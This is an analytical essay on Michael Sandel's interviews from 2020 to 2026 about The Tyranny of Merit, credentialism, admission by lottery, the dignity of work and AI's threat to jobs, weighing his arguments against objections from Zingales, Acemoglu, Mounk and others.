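# Michael Sandel in conversation on meritocracy, work and technology since 2020

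## The conversations and the book behind them

Michael Sandel is an American political philosopher who has taught at Harvard University since 1980. His undergraduate course "Justice", which Harvard put online for free, has drawn tens of millions of viewers. In 2025 he won the Berggruen Prize for Philosophy and Culture, which Sandbu (2026), in *The pessimist who became a prophet*, likened to a Nobel for public philosophers. His book *The Tyranny of Merit* came out in September 2020, and he has been explaining and defending it ever since in podcasts, broadcasts, lectures and published interviews. The earliest conversations were in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. In the latest ones, he and his hosts talk more and more about artificial intelligence (AI).

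### The argument of the book

Sandel summarised the argument in *The Tyranny of Merit with Michael Sandel*, a September 2023 episode of the podcast Pitchfork Economics. Over four or five decades, market-driven globalisation widened inequalities of income and wealth, and attitudes to success changed at the same time. People who landed on top came to believe that their success was their own doing and so they deserved whatever the market paid them. By the same reasoning, people who struggled must deserve their lot too. This made the winners proud and humiliated the losers. Sandel thinks this humiliation goes a long way to explain the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's election in 2016 and working people's estrangement from centre-left parties.

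Meritocracy, in this argument, means a system that gives people positions and rewards according to talent and effort, together with the belief that the winners of a fair contest deserve what they win. Sandel disputes the belief. He does not think that being the best person for a job means someone morally deserves everything it pays. He has no objection to choosing people for their competence, and has told several interviewers that he would want a well-qualified surgeon if he needed surgery.

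Much of his case concerns credentialism, the habit of treating degrees, above all from selective universities, as the measure of a person's worth or fitness to govern. In the 1990s and 2000s, he says, centre-left politicians responded to stagnant wages and lost jobs by advising people to go to college. Bill Clinton's slogan was that what you earn depends on what you learn. Sandel thinks this advice carries an insult, because it implies that people without degrees who are doing badly have only themselves to blame. Only about 35% of Americans have a four-year degree, and on Pitchfork Economics he said that about 5% of members of the House of Representatives lack one. These figures show how thoroughly graduates dominate politics, but not that non-graduates voted as they did because they felt insulted. For that link, Sandel relies mainly on his reading of the politicians' rhetoric.

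He also points out that actual societies fall well short of the meritocratic ideal. In a lecture of August 2020, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published as part of Sandel, Lears and Smith's *Does Meritocracy Destroy the Common Good?* (2021), he said that Ivy League colleges have more students from the richest 1% of families than from the entire bottom half. He also cited a study of 1,800 colleges by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues, in which fewer than 2% of all students came from the poorest fifth of families and ended up among the top fifth of earners.

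That number is less dramatic than it sounds, because it is a share of all students, not just the poor ones. If family income made no difference, a fifth of a college's students would come from the poorest fifth of families, and a fifth of those would reach the top fifth, for a figure of 4%. American colleges manage less than half of that, which is bad but far from zero. Sandel attributes much of the problem to admissions. He says a poor student who gets into Harvard has a good chance of rising, but Harvard admits very few of them.

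Sandel's main argument does not depend on any of this, though. He claims that even a perfect meritocracy would damage the common good, because the successful would forget both their luck and their debts to other people. Here he follows Michael Young, the British sociologist and Labour Party member who coined the word "meritocracy" in his 1958 satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy*. Young meant it as a warning, and wrote as if looking back from 2034 on a Britain close to revolution. He was glad to see the old class system go, but he saw a drawback. As Sandel explains it, a serf could tell himself that the lord was luckier than he was but no better, whereas someone who loses a fair contest has to suspect that he was not good enough.

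On Pitchfork Economics, Sandel added that the revolt Young predicted had arrived in 2016, 18 years ahead of schedule. This assumes a disputed point, that the votes of 2016 were a revolt against meritocracy rather than chiefly about, say, immigration or wages.

### Thirteen conversations, 2020 to 2026

How much can safely be attributed to Sandel depends on the form in which each conversation is available. Four podcasts have full transcripts. Rob Johnson of the Institute for New Economic Thinking recorded INET's *A Spirit of Civic Activism* (2020) three months before the book came out. The economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean interviewed Sandel for their podcast Capitalisn't, and the University of Chicago's business school published the exchange as Chicago Booth Review's *The Cost of Meritocracy* (2021). Pitchfork Economics, hosted by the investor Nick Hanauer and his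 colleague David Goldstein, also posts its transcripts. Tristan Harris hosted Center for Humane Technology's *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* (2025), and the advocacy non-profit, which he co-founded, posted the transcript on its Substack newsletter.

These transcripts preserve the back-and-forth but contain transcription errors. In the Capitalisn't transcript, Sandel wants to direct technology "to affirm the dignity of worth", where he almost certainly said "work". In the INET transcript, he thanks Johnson for a "wonderful praise", where he must have said "phrase".

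Four more conversations are available as prepared text. The Academy edited its lecture, along with the replies by the historian Jackson Lears and the actress and playwright Anna Deavere Smith. Bret Stephens, editor-in-chief of the journal Sapir, condensed his interview with Sandel, *The Limits of Meritocracy*. Harvard Magazine's *Making Waves with Philosophy* consists of excerpts from an October 2025 interview, sorted by theme and without the questions. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, interviewed Sandel for the opinion site Project Syndicate, and *Reclaiming Democracy From the Market* (Sandel and Acemoglu 2026) presents their exchange in finished paragraphs under headings. These texts are a good guide to Sandel's considered position but a worse one to how he copes under pressure, since an editor may have cut a hesitation or a follow-up question.

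That leaves five conversations for which the public record is a recording and, at most, a short description:

- David Runciman and Helen Thompson had Sandel on their podcast Talking Politics, in an episode that the London Review of Books lists as Runciman, Thompson and Sandel's *The Case Against Meritocracy* (2020).
- Meghna Chakrabarti interviewed him on the radio for WBUR's *The Trap Of Meritocracy* (2020).
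- The writer and podcaster Sam Harris (2020), in *Success, Failure, & the Common Good*, covered luck, tax and the backlash against elites with him.
- The political scientist Yascha Mounk argued with him in Persuasion's *Is It Time to Abandon Meritocracy?*
- At the World Economic Forum in Davos he led an audience discussion, Sandel's *Ethics in the Age of AI*.

Hosts and producers wrote the descriptions, so quotations from them are not Sandel's own words. In Mounk's summary, for instance, Sandel concludes that it is time to abandon the meritocratic ideal, yet he told McLean that "merit in general is a good thing". The lack of a transcript matters most for Mounk's episode, because Mounk billed it as a debate and argued for making society live up to the ideal. Hanauer and Goldstein, by contrast, were allies from the start, and Goldstein told Sandel that they were in "violent agreement". The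 written record therefore leans towards friendly hosts, and most of the disagreement in it comes from two economists, Zingales and Acemoglu.

| Date | Host or occasion | Format | Main subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2020 | Rob Johnson | Podcast | Pandemic, essential workers, protest | Transcript, INET |
| 24 August 2020 | American Academy, with Lears and Smith | Online lecture and discussion | Universities as sorting machines | Edited text, Sandel and colleagues |
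| 15 September 2020 | Meghna Chakrabarti, On Point | Radio broadcast | Meritocracy's path from satire to creed | Audio, WBUR |
| 24 September 2020 | David Runciman and Helen Thompson, Talking Politics | Podcast | Credentialism, education, democracy | Audio and summary, Runciman and colleagues |
| 22 October 2020 | Sam Harris, Making Sense | Podcast | Luck, elites, tax, higher education | Audio and list of topics, Harris |
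| Undated; the book was new | Yascha Mounk, The Good Fight | Podcast debate | Whether to abandon meritocracy or repair it | Audio and summary, Persuasion |
| 12 August 2021 | Luigi Zingales and Bethany McLean, Capitalisn't | Podcast | Costs of meritocracy, alternatives to it | Transcript, Chicago Booth Review |
| June 2022 | Bret Stephens, Sapir | Journal interview | Universities and social mobility | Edited text, Sandel and Stephens |
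| 26 September 2023 | Nick Hanauer and David Goldstein | Podcast | Populism, credentialism, party politics | Transcript, Pitchfork Economics |
| 2024 | World Economic Forum, Davos | 30-minute audience session | Ethics of AI | Video and summary, Sandel |
| 26 June 2025 | Tristan Harris, Your Undivided Attention | Podcast | AI, abundance and human dignity | Summary; transcript on Substack, Center for Humane Technology |
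| October 2025 | Harvard Magazine | Magazine interview | Civic life, merit, public discourse | Excerpts, Harvard Magazine |
| March 2026 | Daron Acemoglu, Project Syndicate | Published interview | Merit, markets, community, AI | Prepared text, Sandel and Acemoglu |

### From essential workers to AI

Sandel first applied the argument to the pandemic. Talking to Johnson in June 2020, he asked whether the slogan "we're all in this together" was true. People who could work from home were experiencing the pandemic very differently from those who worked in hospitals, grocery stores and warehouses, or in delivery and sanitation. Americans had started to call these people essential workers, yet they often received the lowest rewards and the least recognition in the economy. Sandel thought the question of what kind of economy it should be was more important than when to reopen it.

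The example suited him because people could see the gap between these workers' pay and their importance without a theory of justice. Many of them had no degree and low pay, and the rest of the public had just discovered that it could not do without them.

Sandel has discussed the pandemic several times and drawn different lessons from it. On Capitalisn't in 2021 he recalled the people, especially in Italy, who stood on their balconies in the evening and clapped for medical and other essential workers. He thought the applause was a real form of honour but no substitute for better pay. In October 2025 he told Harvard Magazine that the pandemic had isolated people and deepened their distrust of experts, because officials who had to decide whether to close schools said they were just following the science and so avoided a political judgement. In conversation with Acemoglu in 2026, he described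 the pandemic as a lost opportunity, because the country could have debated how to bring pay and esteem closer to what people contribute but instead went back to business as usual.

In the middle years of this period, Sandel talked with Stephens mostly about universities, and cited a calculation by the economist Isabel Sawhill that the US government spent $164 billion a year helping students through higher education and $1.1 billion on vocational and technical training. With Hanauer and Goldstein he talked mostly about how the Democrats had lost working-class voters. Neither the pandemic nor AI was the main topic in those years, and technology came up only in passing. In 2021 he had told Zingales that detaching esteem from income would take a public debate about tax, distribution, production and the direction of technology, then moved on to other subjects.

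The change is clear in discussions of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no requirement to work. In 2023 Sandel raised it himself as a remedy for unequal incomes, and said it would be good in itself but would not solve the problem of recognition. In 2026 Acemoglu raised it as a remedy for jobs lost to AI and made the same criticism. The threat is now machines that could take over the work through which people earn recognition.

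The Davos session and the episode with Tristan Harris came between those dates. The Davos session was about how AI, chatbots and big data might change what it means to be human. The Harris episode was about the technology industry's promise of cheap goods and a high income for all, which the episode's producers compared to the promise that advocates of globalisation had made a generation earlier. The comparison helps explain how Sandel could take up AI without a new theory, since he had already spent years examining a promise of shared prosperity that left many people with less esteem as well as lower pay.

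Some of the shift, however, is in how the conversations are presented. Sandel and Acemoglu spend most of their conversation on merit, finance, inequality and the claims of community, and reach AI only in the last part, when Acemoglu raises it. Yet the Berggruen Institute's *Michael Sandel Interview in Project Syndicate* presents it as a reflection on how democracy can endure in an age of AI. Harvard Magazine likewise put AI first in its list of the era's upheavals, though Sandel does not mention it in the excerpts the magazine printed. Hosts have clearly become keener to ask him about AI, but his account of what went wrong with meritocracy is nearly the same in 2026 as in 2020, in places word for word.

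## Do the winners of a fair contest deserve their rewards?

Sandel rejects the principle that, in his stock phrase, "insofar as chances are equal, the winners deserve their winnings." Philosophers distinguish desert, what a person morally deserves, from entitlement, what a person is due under the rules. The holder of a winning raffle ticket is entitled to the prize, but hardly anyone would say she deserves it. Sandel thinks successful people are more like her than they suppose. He argues that chances are not in fact equal, and that even if they were, the winners would still owe their talents, and the demand for those talents, to luck. He thinks that believing otherwise makes them proud and humiliates everyone else.

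### Unequal chances

In an interview for Sapir, Stephens asked Sandel about elite education. Sandel replied that about 70% of students at the 140 most selective colleges and universities in the United States come from the richest quarter of families and 10% from the poorer half. If family income made no difference, the shares would be 25% and 50%. Assuming that rich and poor families have similar numbers of children, a child from the richest quarter is about 14 times as likely to study at one of these colleges as a child from the poorer half.

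That measures access to a small group of colleges, whereas the 2% figure from Chetty's team, which Sandel also gave Stephens, covers colleges of all kinds. For mobility in society as a whole, he cites the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as he did on Pitchfork Economics. The OECD estimated that a family in the poorest tenth would need two generations to reach the median income in Denmark and five in the United States. These estimates extrapolate from present mobility rates, so the contrast between the countries is more informative than either number.

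Nobody in the transcripts disputes that chances are unequal, but the speakers disagree about what follows from this. Mounk, introducing his debate with Sandel for Persuasion, asked whether society should keep the meritocratic ideal, do more to live up to it, and guarantee people a decent life whether they succeed or fail. Danielle Sassoon, a former US attorney who spoke alongside Sandel at Duke University, took a similar position, according to the Kenan Institute for Ethics' *Why Michael Sandel Thinks Universities Should Change Their Admissions Models*. She agreed with him about several flaws in admissions, including the preference for the children of alumni, but was not ready to abandon meritocracy. She blamed the country's divisions on the erosion of national unity and civic duty.

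Sandel's general answer to people who want to repair meritocracy is that a perfect one would have the same fault. FAIR Harvard's *The Revolt against the Elites with Michael Sandel* quotes him telling the economist Glenn Loury that even genuine equality of opportunity would not dissolve the hubris of the successful or the humiliation of the rest. That answers only half of Mounk's proposal. The other half, a decent life for everyone, would make losing much less harmful, and Sandel wants that too. He told Stephens that the country should worry less about arming people for competition and more about making life better for everyone who contributes, whatever their credentials. Sandel and Mounk still differ on whether a comfortable life would stop people who lost the competition from feeling like failures, which Sandel thinks it would not.

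There is also a limit to how fair the contest can be. In Stone Center's *Joseph Fishkins Podcast Transcript* (2025), from a University of Chicago research centre, the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin explains that parents give their children different opportunities. The law can restrain those differences, but removing them would mean making everyone bring up children in much the same way, which Fishkin thinks we would not want even in an ideal society. If he is right, Sandel's condition, "insofar as chances are equal", never fully holds. That seems to help Mounk as much as Sandel, since a consistent meritocrat then has good reason to be modest about his success, and can be modest without giving up the ideal.

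Stephens raised a different worry, about what people would lose without meritocracy. He said it had been one of the great blessings for American Jews because it let them into universities and then into areas of public and private life that had been closed to them. In Stone Center's *Jahel Queralt Transcript* (2026), Jahel Queralt also calls herself a product of meritocracy. She was born to a teenage mother in a very poor family in a small town, and no one in the family had been to university. Good public schools, attentive teachers and scholarships helped her advance.

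Sandel replied that the principle Stephens cared about was equality of opportunity, which means that no one should be held back by poverty or prejudice. Sandel supports that principle too. He called it a remedial ideal and said he objected to the further claim that the winners deserve what they win. The distinction is sound, and nothing in Queralt's story requires her to deserve her success in his sense. But besides the removal of barriers, outsiders have needed a way to prove themselves to people inclined to doubt them. *Meritocracy and Its Discontents*, a review of Sandel's book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes a class at Berkeley that split over whether to drop letter grades. Many of those who wanted to keep them were first-generation students and students of colour, who feared that without grades, employers would rely on stereotypes and hire people like themselves. Sandel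 can accept this, because grades can help people get hired without anyone treating them as a measure of moral worth, but the example makes ranking people look less like a mere habit of the privileged.

### The luck of talent and the luck of demand

Sandel argues that even if everyone started level, the winners would still owe part of their success to luck. In late 2020 he spoke to Hugo Scott-Gall, who hosts a podcast for the investment firm William Blair, and used the example of the basketball player LeBron James, whose team had just won the championship. James practises hard, Sandel said, but so do many players who are not as good or as highly paid. James is also lucky to have his gift and to live in a society that loves basketball and pays lavishly for it, whereas people in the Renaissance cared more about fresco painters.

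These are two separate arguments, and the second is better. Many people will reply to the first that James's talent is part of who he is, and that he can deserve something because of it without having deserved the talent itself. We admire a rescuer's courage without asking whether she earned her brave temperament. The first argument also extends beyond talent. If talent is luck, the capacity for hard work probably is too, since it depends on temperament and upbringing, and it becomes difficult to say that anyone deserves anything.

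The argument from demand avoids all this. In fifteenth-century Florence, James would have earned little or nothing from basketball, even with the same gift and the same devotion to practice. Whatever he deserves for his talent and effort is the same in both places, so talent and effort cannot justify the whole difference in income. It doesn't follow that he deserves none of it. A defender of his salary could also say that he deserves it for the pleasure he gives to millions of people, which the Florentines would not have had. Sandel denies that pay measures contribution, but the Renaissance example doesn't show this, so he needs other arguments for it.

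Much of the time Sandel claims only what the example supports. On Pitchfork Economics he criticized the belief that winners deserve the *full* bounty the market bestows on them. He pointed out to Scott-Gall that virtuosos account for a relatively small part of actual inequality. When Scott-Gall brought up Warren Buffett's remark that his life would have been completely different if he had been born in the middle of Africa instead of Nebraska, Sandel agreed at once.

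Sandel is less clear about whether people can deserve anything for what they contribute. In The Glenn Show's *Michael Sandel* (2023), Loury asked him whether innovators shouldn't reap their rewards. The argument from luck doesn't rule out a yes. Sandel had told Zingales in 2021 that anyone whose work is valuable to the economy and the common good ought to get money for it as well as applause, which sounds very like a claim that people deserve rewards for their contribution rather than their talent. A listener who commented on the Mounk episode at Persuasion pointed out that if the public voted to pay more for jobs it thought meritorious, the people who held those jobs would be even more confident that they deserved the money. Sandel could say that such pay would be encouragement or recognition and not a moral prize, but it is hard to see why the recipients would feel the difference.

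### What the surgeon example shows

Sandel uses the example of a well-qualified surgeon, and often a well-qualified pilot, to separate filling jobs by competence from rewarding people by merit. Defenders of meritocracy tend to treat the two as one. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan, for instance, in Stone Center's *Thomas Mulligan Transcript* (2026), defines a meritocracy as a society with equal opportunity that distributes scarce goods "like jobs and income" strictly by merit. Sandel would accept this for jobs but not for income. In History News Network's *Michael J. Sandel on the Dark Side of Meritocracy*, from an interview with Nils Gilman of the magazine Noema, he distinguishes merit as competence, which he calls a good thing, from meritocracy as a system of rule, which allocates income, wealth, power and honour according to what people supposedly deserve.

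A patient chooses a good surgeon in order to get better, and how the surgeon became good is irrelevant to that choice. Zingales made this point more sharply than Sandel did, in the discussion with McLean that followed their interview for Chicago Booth Review. He compared a general's son, who grew up among soldiers and is now slightly better at running an army, with someone who came from nowhere. Zingales said the outsider is more meritorious, but in a war he would want the general's son. Armies recognise this difference by giving medals for merit and promotions for ability. Zingales suggested calling such a system a "talentocracy". McLean objected that the distinction works in an army because the pay gaps there are modest. It works less well in occupations where the person who gets the job also gets a fortune.

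Her objection bears on how much to pay the surgeon, which the surgeon example leaves open. Zingales had raised this in the interview, asking Sandel whether it isn't better to have a system that produces as much as possible, and then redistribute. Sandel answered, "It depends on the maximum amount of what," and cited hedge-fund speculation and sugary drinks, which count towards GDP without doing much good. That's a fair complaint about GDP, but it avoids the question. Sandel grants that the surgeon's work is worthwhile, and a society that wants enough good surgeons may have to pay them well.

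A person could accept Sandel's argument about luck and desert without concluding that anyone's salary should change. Sandel told Zingales that he agreed with the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek that markets reward morally accidental things, such as having a skill that happens to be scarce. But Hayek drew no egalitarian conclusion from this. He defended market rewards on other grounds, which Zingales took to be efficiency and Sandel took to be liberty.

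The journalist Adrian Wooldridge opposed Sandel in Intelligence Squared's *Debate* on whether society needs more meritocracy or less, but their views on this question may be closer than that suggests. In Capitalisn't's *Revisiting The Meritocracy Debate With Adrian Wooldridge And Michael Sandel*, the hosts say Wooldridge thinks that meritocracy is generally beneficial and that society needs to take the notion of merit back from the elites. Fairness Foundation's *The Tyranny of Merit* describes a panel that included both men. By that account, the panel agreed that economic incentives need to be separated from moral recognition, and someone suggested that society could "bribe" the talented to work for the common good without honouring them for it.

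If Wooldridge accepts that, he has given up the part of meritocracy that Sandel attacks most. But one of Sandel's own remarks gives a reason to doubt that the bargain would last. When Zingales proposed making up for low pay with social esteem, Sandel said that the two are not so easy to separate. He gave the example of star athletes in contract disputes, who invariably say that it's not about the money but about respect. In a society that treats pay as a sign of respect, people will see a large enough bribe as an honour.

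### Pride and humiliation

Scott-Gall began his interview by asking whether Sandel disliked meritocracy itself or only the attitudes it produces. Sandel said that the two were hard to separate, then that it was "mainly the attitudes". Scott-Gall asked whether a more sympathetic meritocracy was possible. Sandel found it hard to imagine, because people who believe they deserve the fruits of their talent tend to forget their luck: "There's almost a built-in tendency, I suspect." But he added that if a culture could somehow keep a sense of luck alive, perhaps it could have a meritocracy less prone to hubris.

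That is a large concession. If the pride comes from selecting people by ability, then selecting surgeons that way will produce it too, even among people who accept Sandel's distinction between competence and desert. If it comes instead from believing that winners deserve their rewards, a society could drop that belief, keep selecting by ability, and have roughly the sympathetic meritocracy that Scott-Gall described. Sandel favours the second explanation when he defends choosing surgeons by ability, but leans towards the first when he says that even a perfect meritocracy would go bad.

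Zingales pressed Sandel on the same point a year later, asking whether he wanted to undermine the system that allocates people to jobs or just to remove the arrogance from it. Zingales, a professor's son, had grown up in a small university town in northern Italy where professors were not especially well paid and nobody treated income as a measure of worth. Sandel liked the example and said that he certainly wanted to disempower the arrogance, but that detaching money from esteem would be an ambitious political undertaking. He never said that he would allocate jobs differently. Zingales's example also suggests that esteem need not depend on income, at least in a small place and for one profession.

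Sandel's main evidence that meritocratic belief produces the pride is a coincidence in time. He told Scott-Gall that meritocratic hubris had intensified over the same four decades as inequality, almost as if those on top felt a growing need to justify their winnings. Zingales offered McLean the same explanation after their interview, saying that as incomes diverged, the rich came under more pressure to say they deserved theirs. But this explanation implies that inequality produces the belief that the rich deserve their incomes, so the obvious remedy is to reduce inequality. Sandel told Hanauer that this would help but would not be enough.

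Sandel also likes to cite Max Weber, who observed a century ago that the fortunate want to believe they deserve their good fortune. This slightly weakens Sandel's argument. If the fortunate have always wanted this, noblemen must have wanted it too, and it is less obvious that meritocracy made anything worse for the people at the top. It may still have made things worse at the bottom, where Sandel's comparison with the serf applies. But when Goldstein asked him to compare an aristocracy with an equally unequal meritocracy, he conceded that a poor person could reasonably choose the meritocracy in the hope that his children might rise.

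Athletes raise another difficulty. Zingales noticed that people don't seem to mind athletes' enormous incomes, and suspected that this is because everyone can see their talent in action. McLean agreed. If they are right, people may resent elites less because they lost to talented people than because they doubt the winners are that talented, in which case a fairer and more transparent contest would reduce the resentment. Sandel could answer that hardly any basketball fans have competed with LeBron James or planned their lives around beating him, whereas politicians have told a whole population that its living depends on going to college. That is a fair distinction, but it makes the humiliation depend on how many people must enter the contest and how much they stand to lose, both of which could change without anyone giving up on merit.

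McLean asked Sandel what should replace meritocracy, and whether the only alternative was to guarantee equal outcomes. Sandel said it wasn't. Beyond equality of opportunity, he wants what he calls a broad democratic equality of condition, in which people of different classes send their children to the same schools, use the same parks and buses, and can all live with dignity. He gave the same answer when Stephens asked whether the remedy was "equity". The idea is appealing, and regular contact with people who do other jobs might well make the successful less smug. But a society could have all of this and still fill its jobs by competition. McLean said afterwards that Sandel's solutions came down to talking about the problem, and Zingales thought Sandel's critique was much stronger than his proposals.

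### Admission by lottery

Sandel does have one proposal that would change how a contest works, which is for universities like Harvard and Stanford to admit students by lottery. According to Runciman and Carr's notes to his Talking Politics episode, *Michael Sandel on the Case Against Meritocracy*, each has more than 40,000 applicants for about 2,000 places, and most of them are qualified. Sandel told Scott-Gall that the admissions office would first remove the applicants who could not do the work, leaving perhaps 20,000 or 25,000, and then draw the class at random from the rest. An applicant's chances would be about 1 in 20 before the first stage and between 1 in 10 and 1 in 12 or 13 after it.

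One of his reasons is that admissions officers cannot tell which 18-year-olds will go on to do great things, apart from a handful of mathematical prodigies. His example is Tom Brady, perhaps the greatest quarterback in American football history, who was picked 199th in the draft. Sandel said that Brady was 18 at the time, but he was 22 and had played in college. That makes the scouts' mistake more striking, since they had more to go on than an admissions officer has. Still, one famous mistake doesn't show that selectors do no better than chance. Zingales, speaking of bureaucracies, granted that measuring talent is fraught but said that this was no reason to stop measuring and pick at random. Sandel's scheme partly answers this objection, since it measures everyone against a threshold and draws lots only among those above it.

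His other reason for a lottery is moral. It would show students, and the parents who have pushed them for years, how much luck there is in getting in. Rejected applicants could blame the draw, as serfs could blame their birth, and admitted ones would find it harder to claim all the credit. Extra tutoring and prizes would not help applicants who had already clearly qualified for the draw, so some of the pressure on teenagers ought to ease.

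However, some 15,000 to 20,000 applicants would fail to meet the threshold for the lottery, and their rejection would be harsher than it is now, because it would mean they were not good enough rather than unlucky. Competition would shift to the borderline. The draw itself would also do little to change the class mix of students. If 70% of the qualified applicants came from the richest quarter of families, then on average so would 70% of the students. To change that, a university would have to change who applies, how it judges who is qualified, or how many tickets each applicant gets. Sandel told Scott-Gall that colleges should rely less on the SAT, the standardised admissions test, because its scores track family income very closely, and he told Stephens that he favours abolishing preferences for alumni's children and taking account of both race and class. These reforms would do more for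 poor applicants than the lottery would, and a university could adopt them without one.

Winning a place by lottery also might not make students humbler. By Sandel's own account, admission to Harvard already involves a great deal of luck, yet students still attribute it to effort. A formal draw would be harder to explain away, but winners might boast of having qualified for it, or forget it once they had the degree. Scott-Gall asked whether Sandel had put the idea to his students. He had not yet, since the book had only just come out, but he predicted a split vote because years of competition had taught many of them to credit their own hard work. In a lecture at the Harvard Graduate School of Education (2026), he was still asking his audience to reconsider how colleges enrol students.

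An admissions lottery would not change the advantages of a Harvard degree. Employers could still favour Harvard graduates, who would still earn more, and Americans without a four-year degree would be no better off. Sandel himself told Stephens that it would be a mistake to expect any admissions policy to be the main remedy for inequalities of income, wealth and esteem.

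## The dignity of work when machines can do it

Sandel most wants to change how society treats work, which affects far more people than admission to Harvard does. The dignity of work, as he uses the phrase, is the respect and standing that people gain by contributing through their work, apart from their pay. He first made the argument about jobs that had lost status or gone abroad. Hosts now ask him about jobs that a machine might do, which are a harder case for his argument.

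### Fair shares without respect

Sandel distinguishes distributive justice, which is fairness in how a society shares out income, wealth and opportunities, from contributive justice, which is fairness in whose contributions to the common good it recognises and esteems. In Sandel and Acemoglu's interview, he imagined a society that taxes the rich properly and has a strong safety net. A care worker there might have her fair share of the money, with a decent home and no worries about medical bills. But people would still admire fund managers far more than her, and suspect that she does care work because she couldn't get anything better. Sandel thinks she would still suffer an injustice. Acemoglu agreed that tax would not fix this, and said that even taking half of what technology billionaires earn would not rid them of the idea that they are superior.

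People rely on the care worker but give her less regard than they give someone whose work they could more easily do without. One could call this merely rude, since nobody has a right to be admired, but she is asking for regard in return for work that others depend on. On this reading, contributive justice is a kind of reciprocity, and people can claim it only if they contribute something.

In *What Liberals Get Wrong About Work*, a book extract in The Atlantic, Sandel (2020) described contributive justice as an opportunity to win the esteem that goes with producing what others need and value. The condition that people produce something others value starts to matter once machines can do the work. A care worker has the opportunity to contribute but lacks the esteem, and her neighbours could put that right by changing their minds about care. A lorry driver who has lost his job to software no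 longer produces anything for his neighbours to value. Sandel uses the same term for both problems, though they need different remedies.

### Producers, consumers and Walter White

Adam Smith wrote that consumption is the sole purpose of production, and most economists still agree. If they are right, the common good consists in satisfying consumers' preferences, and a person's wage is a reasonable measure of how much they have added to it. Sandel calls this the consumerist conception. He prefers a civic conception, in which citizens have to deliberate about which preferences are worth satisfying, and people matter most to the economy as producers, who use their abilities to meet other people's needs and win esteem for doing so. He thinks people want above all to be needed by those they share a common life with.

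Sandel finds versions of this idea in Aristotle, in Catholic social teaching and in Martin Luther King, who told striking sanitation workers in Memphis in 1968 that the person who picks up the garbage is as significant as the physician, because without him diseases would be rampant. (Sandel places the speech hours before King's assassination, but King gave it on 18 March, more than two weeks earlier.) King's reason is a good one, but automation makes it harder for Sandel to rely on. If a machine collects the garbage, diseases don't spread when the collector stays at home. When an argument bases workers' dignity on the need for their work, it gives that dignity less support as the need declines.

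Sandel's favourite argument against treating pay as the measure of contribution comes from the television series *Breaking Bad*. Walter White, a high-school chemistry teacher, washes cars after school to make ends meet. Then he starts making and selling methamphetamine and earns millions. Nobody would say that his contribution to society rose with his income.

This refutes the claim that pay always matches contribution, but defenders of markets need not make that claim. White's product ruins the people who buy it, and his profits are high partly because the law keeps out ordinary competitors. Sandel's example of a casino mogul is closer to the dispute because casinos are legal. He told Acemoglu that if pay matched contribution, the mogul would have to contribute 5,000 times as much as a nurse, which even the most ardent free-market economist would struggle to defend.

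In *Markets, merit and the dignity of labour*, Sugden (2022) sets out economists' reply and accuses Sandel of mistaking an economic fact for a moral verdict. Economists are not trying to defend the idea that wages measure the moral worth of work. A wage reflects what other people will pay, at the margin, for what a worker produces. Garbage collection as a whole is worth an enormous amount, but if plenty of people can do the job, a city loses little when any one of them leaves, so the wage is low. Workers can therefore be essential and badly paid without anyone having judged them unworthy.

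Sandel could accept the economics, since his complaint is that people treat the wage as a moral verdict anyway. On Pitchfork Economics he said the idea was hard to sustain on a moment's reflection, and Goldstein answered that people in the Hamptons sustain it quite easily. Acemoglu also thinks that much of society has come to see incomes as a true reflection of contribution. So people mostly hold this belief without examining it, and a good counterexample such as Walter White may not do much to change their minds.

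### The promise of abundance

Many technology companies and investors expect AI to make everyone better off. The venture capital firm a16z predicts an "Era of Abundance" in which consumers find new ways to be creative, discover themselves and do the most meaningful work of their lives. The firm describes even work as a benefit to consumers, whereas Sandel would ask who else needs that work.

According to the Center for Humane Technology, Sandel argued in a conversation with Tristan Harris that AI-driven abundance could deepen inequalities and leave society hollow. The worry is that the prosperity might not reach everyone, and that people who did share in it might still lose their dignity once their labour was obsolete. The producers compare the promise of AI abundance to that of globalisation, which they say ended with hollowed-out industrial communities.

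Sandel had described that older promise to Hanauer and Goldstein. Mainstream economists, he said, argued that moving jobs to low-wage countries, deregulating finance and letting capital cross borders freely would help everyone, because the winners' gains could offset the losers' losses. Suppose a trade agreement earns some people $100 and costs others $60. The winners could pay the losers $60 and still be $40 ahead. By this test the agreement is an improvement, whether or not they ever pay. Mounk went over the same argument when he interviewed an economist who had studied the effects of Chinese competition, and he doubted that it works in practice. Sandel's figures from 2020 suggest that in the United States it largely did not. Income per head had risen 85% since 1979, while white men without a four-year degree earned less in real terms than they had then.

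This is good evidence for distrusting promises to share the gains from AI, but much weaker evidence for Sandel's further claim that sharing them would not be enough. People who lost their jobs to globalisation usually lost income and status together, and few got anything like full compensation, so we don't know how resentful they would have been if they had kept their income. Retired people are perhaps the closest test. Many live comfortably without a job, and they don't generally seem humiliated by it. But unlike a 30-year-old whom nobody has ever needed to employ, they can point to the work they used to do, and they stopped at an age when most other people do.

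AI may also spread its losses differently from globalisation. Factory workers lost their jobs to globalisation while many graduates prospered, which made the advice to go to college so insulting. Software that drafts contracts and writes computer code threatens graduates as well. Runciman and Carr's notes to the 2020 Talking Politics episode include the question of whether automation could displace credentialism, and it might. If a degree no longer protects anyone, politicians can hardly tell a redundant warehouse worker that he should have got one. That would remove some of the humiliation Sandel complains of, but there would be more people whom the economy does not need.

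### Who would decide what counts?

Acemoglu pressed Sandel several times on who would supply a better measure of contribution if pay is a poor one. Acemoglu said that esteem develops organically and that he didn't see how anyone could deliberately reshape it. *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, by Gardels, quotes more of the exchange than Project Syndicate printed, including Acemoglu's question of how he and Sandel could be certain that they were right and "the remaining 300 million people" were wrong. Acemoglu feared that intellectual elites, rather than the market, would determine value. He said that opera gets heavy subsidies as high art although its audience is mostly educated and wealthy, while heavy metal, which came out of working-class pubs, gets none.

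Sandel answered that citizens should decide, and that intellectuals should certainly not be the sole arbiters. He added that the alternative was to go on outsourcing the judgement to markets. But elected governments subsidise opera, so democracy has not prevented what Acemoglu fears. People who argue well tend to do well in public deliberation, and many of them have degrees. If Acemoglu is right about how many people now equate income with contribution, a public debate could end up reproducing the market's ranking.

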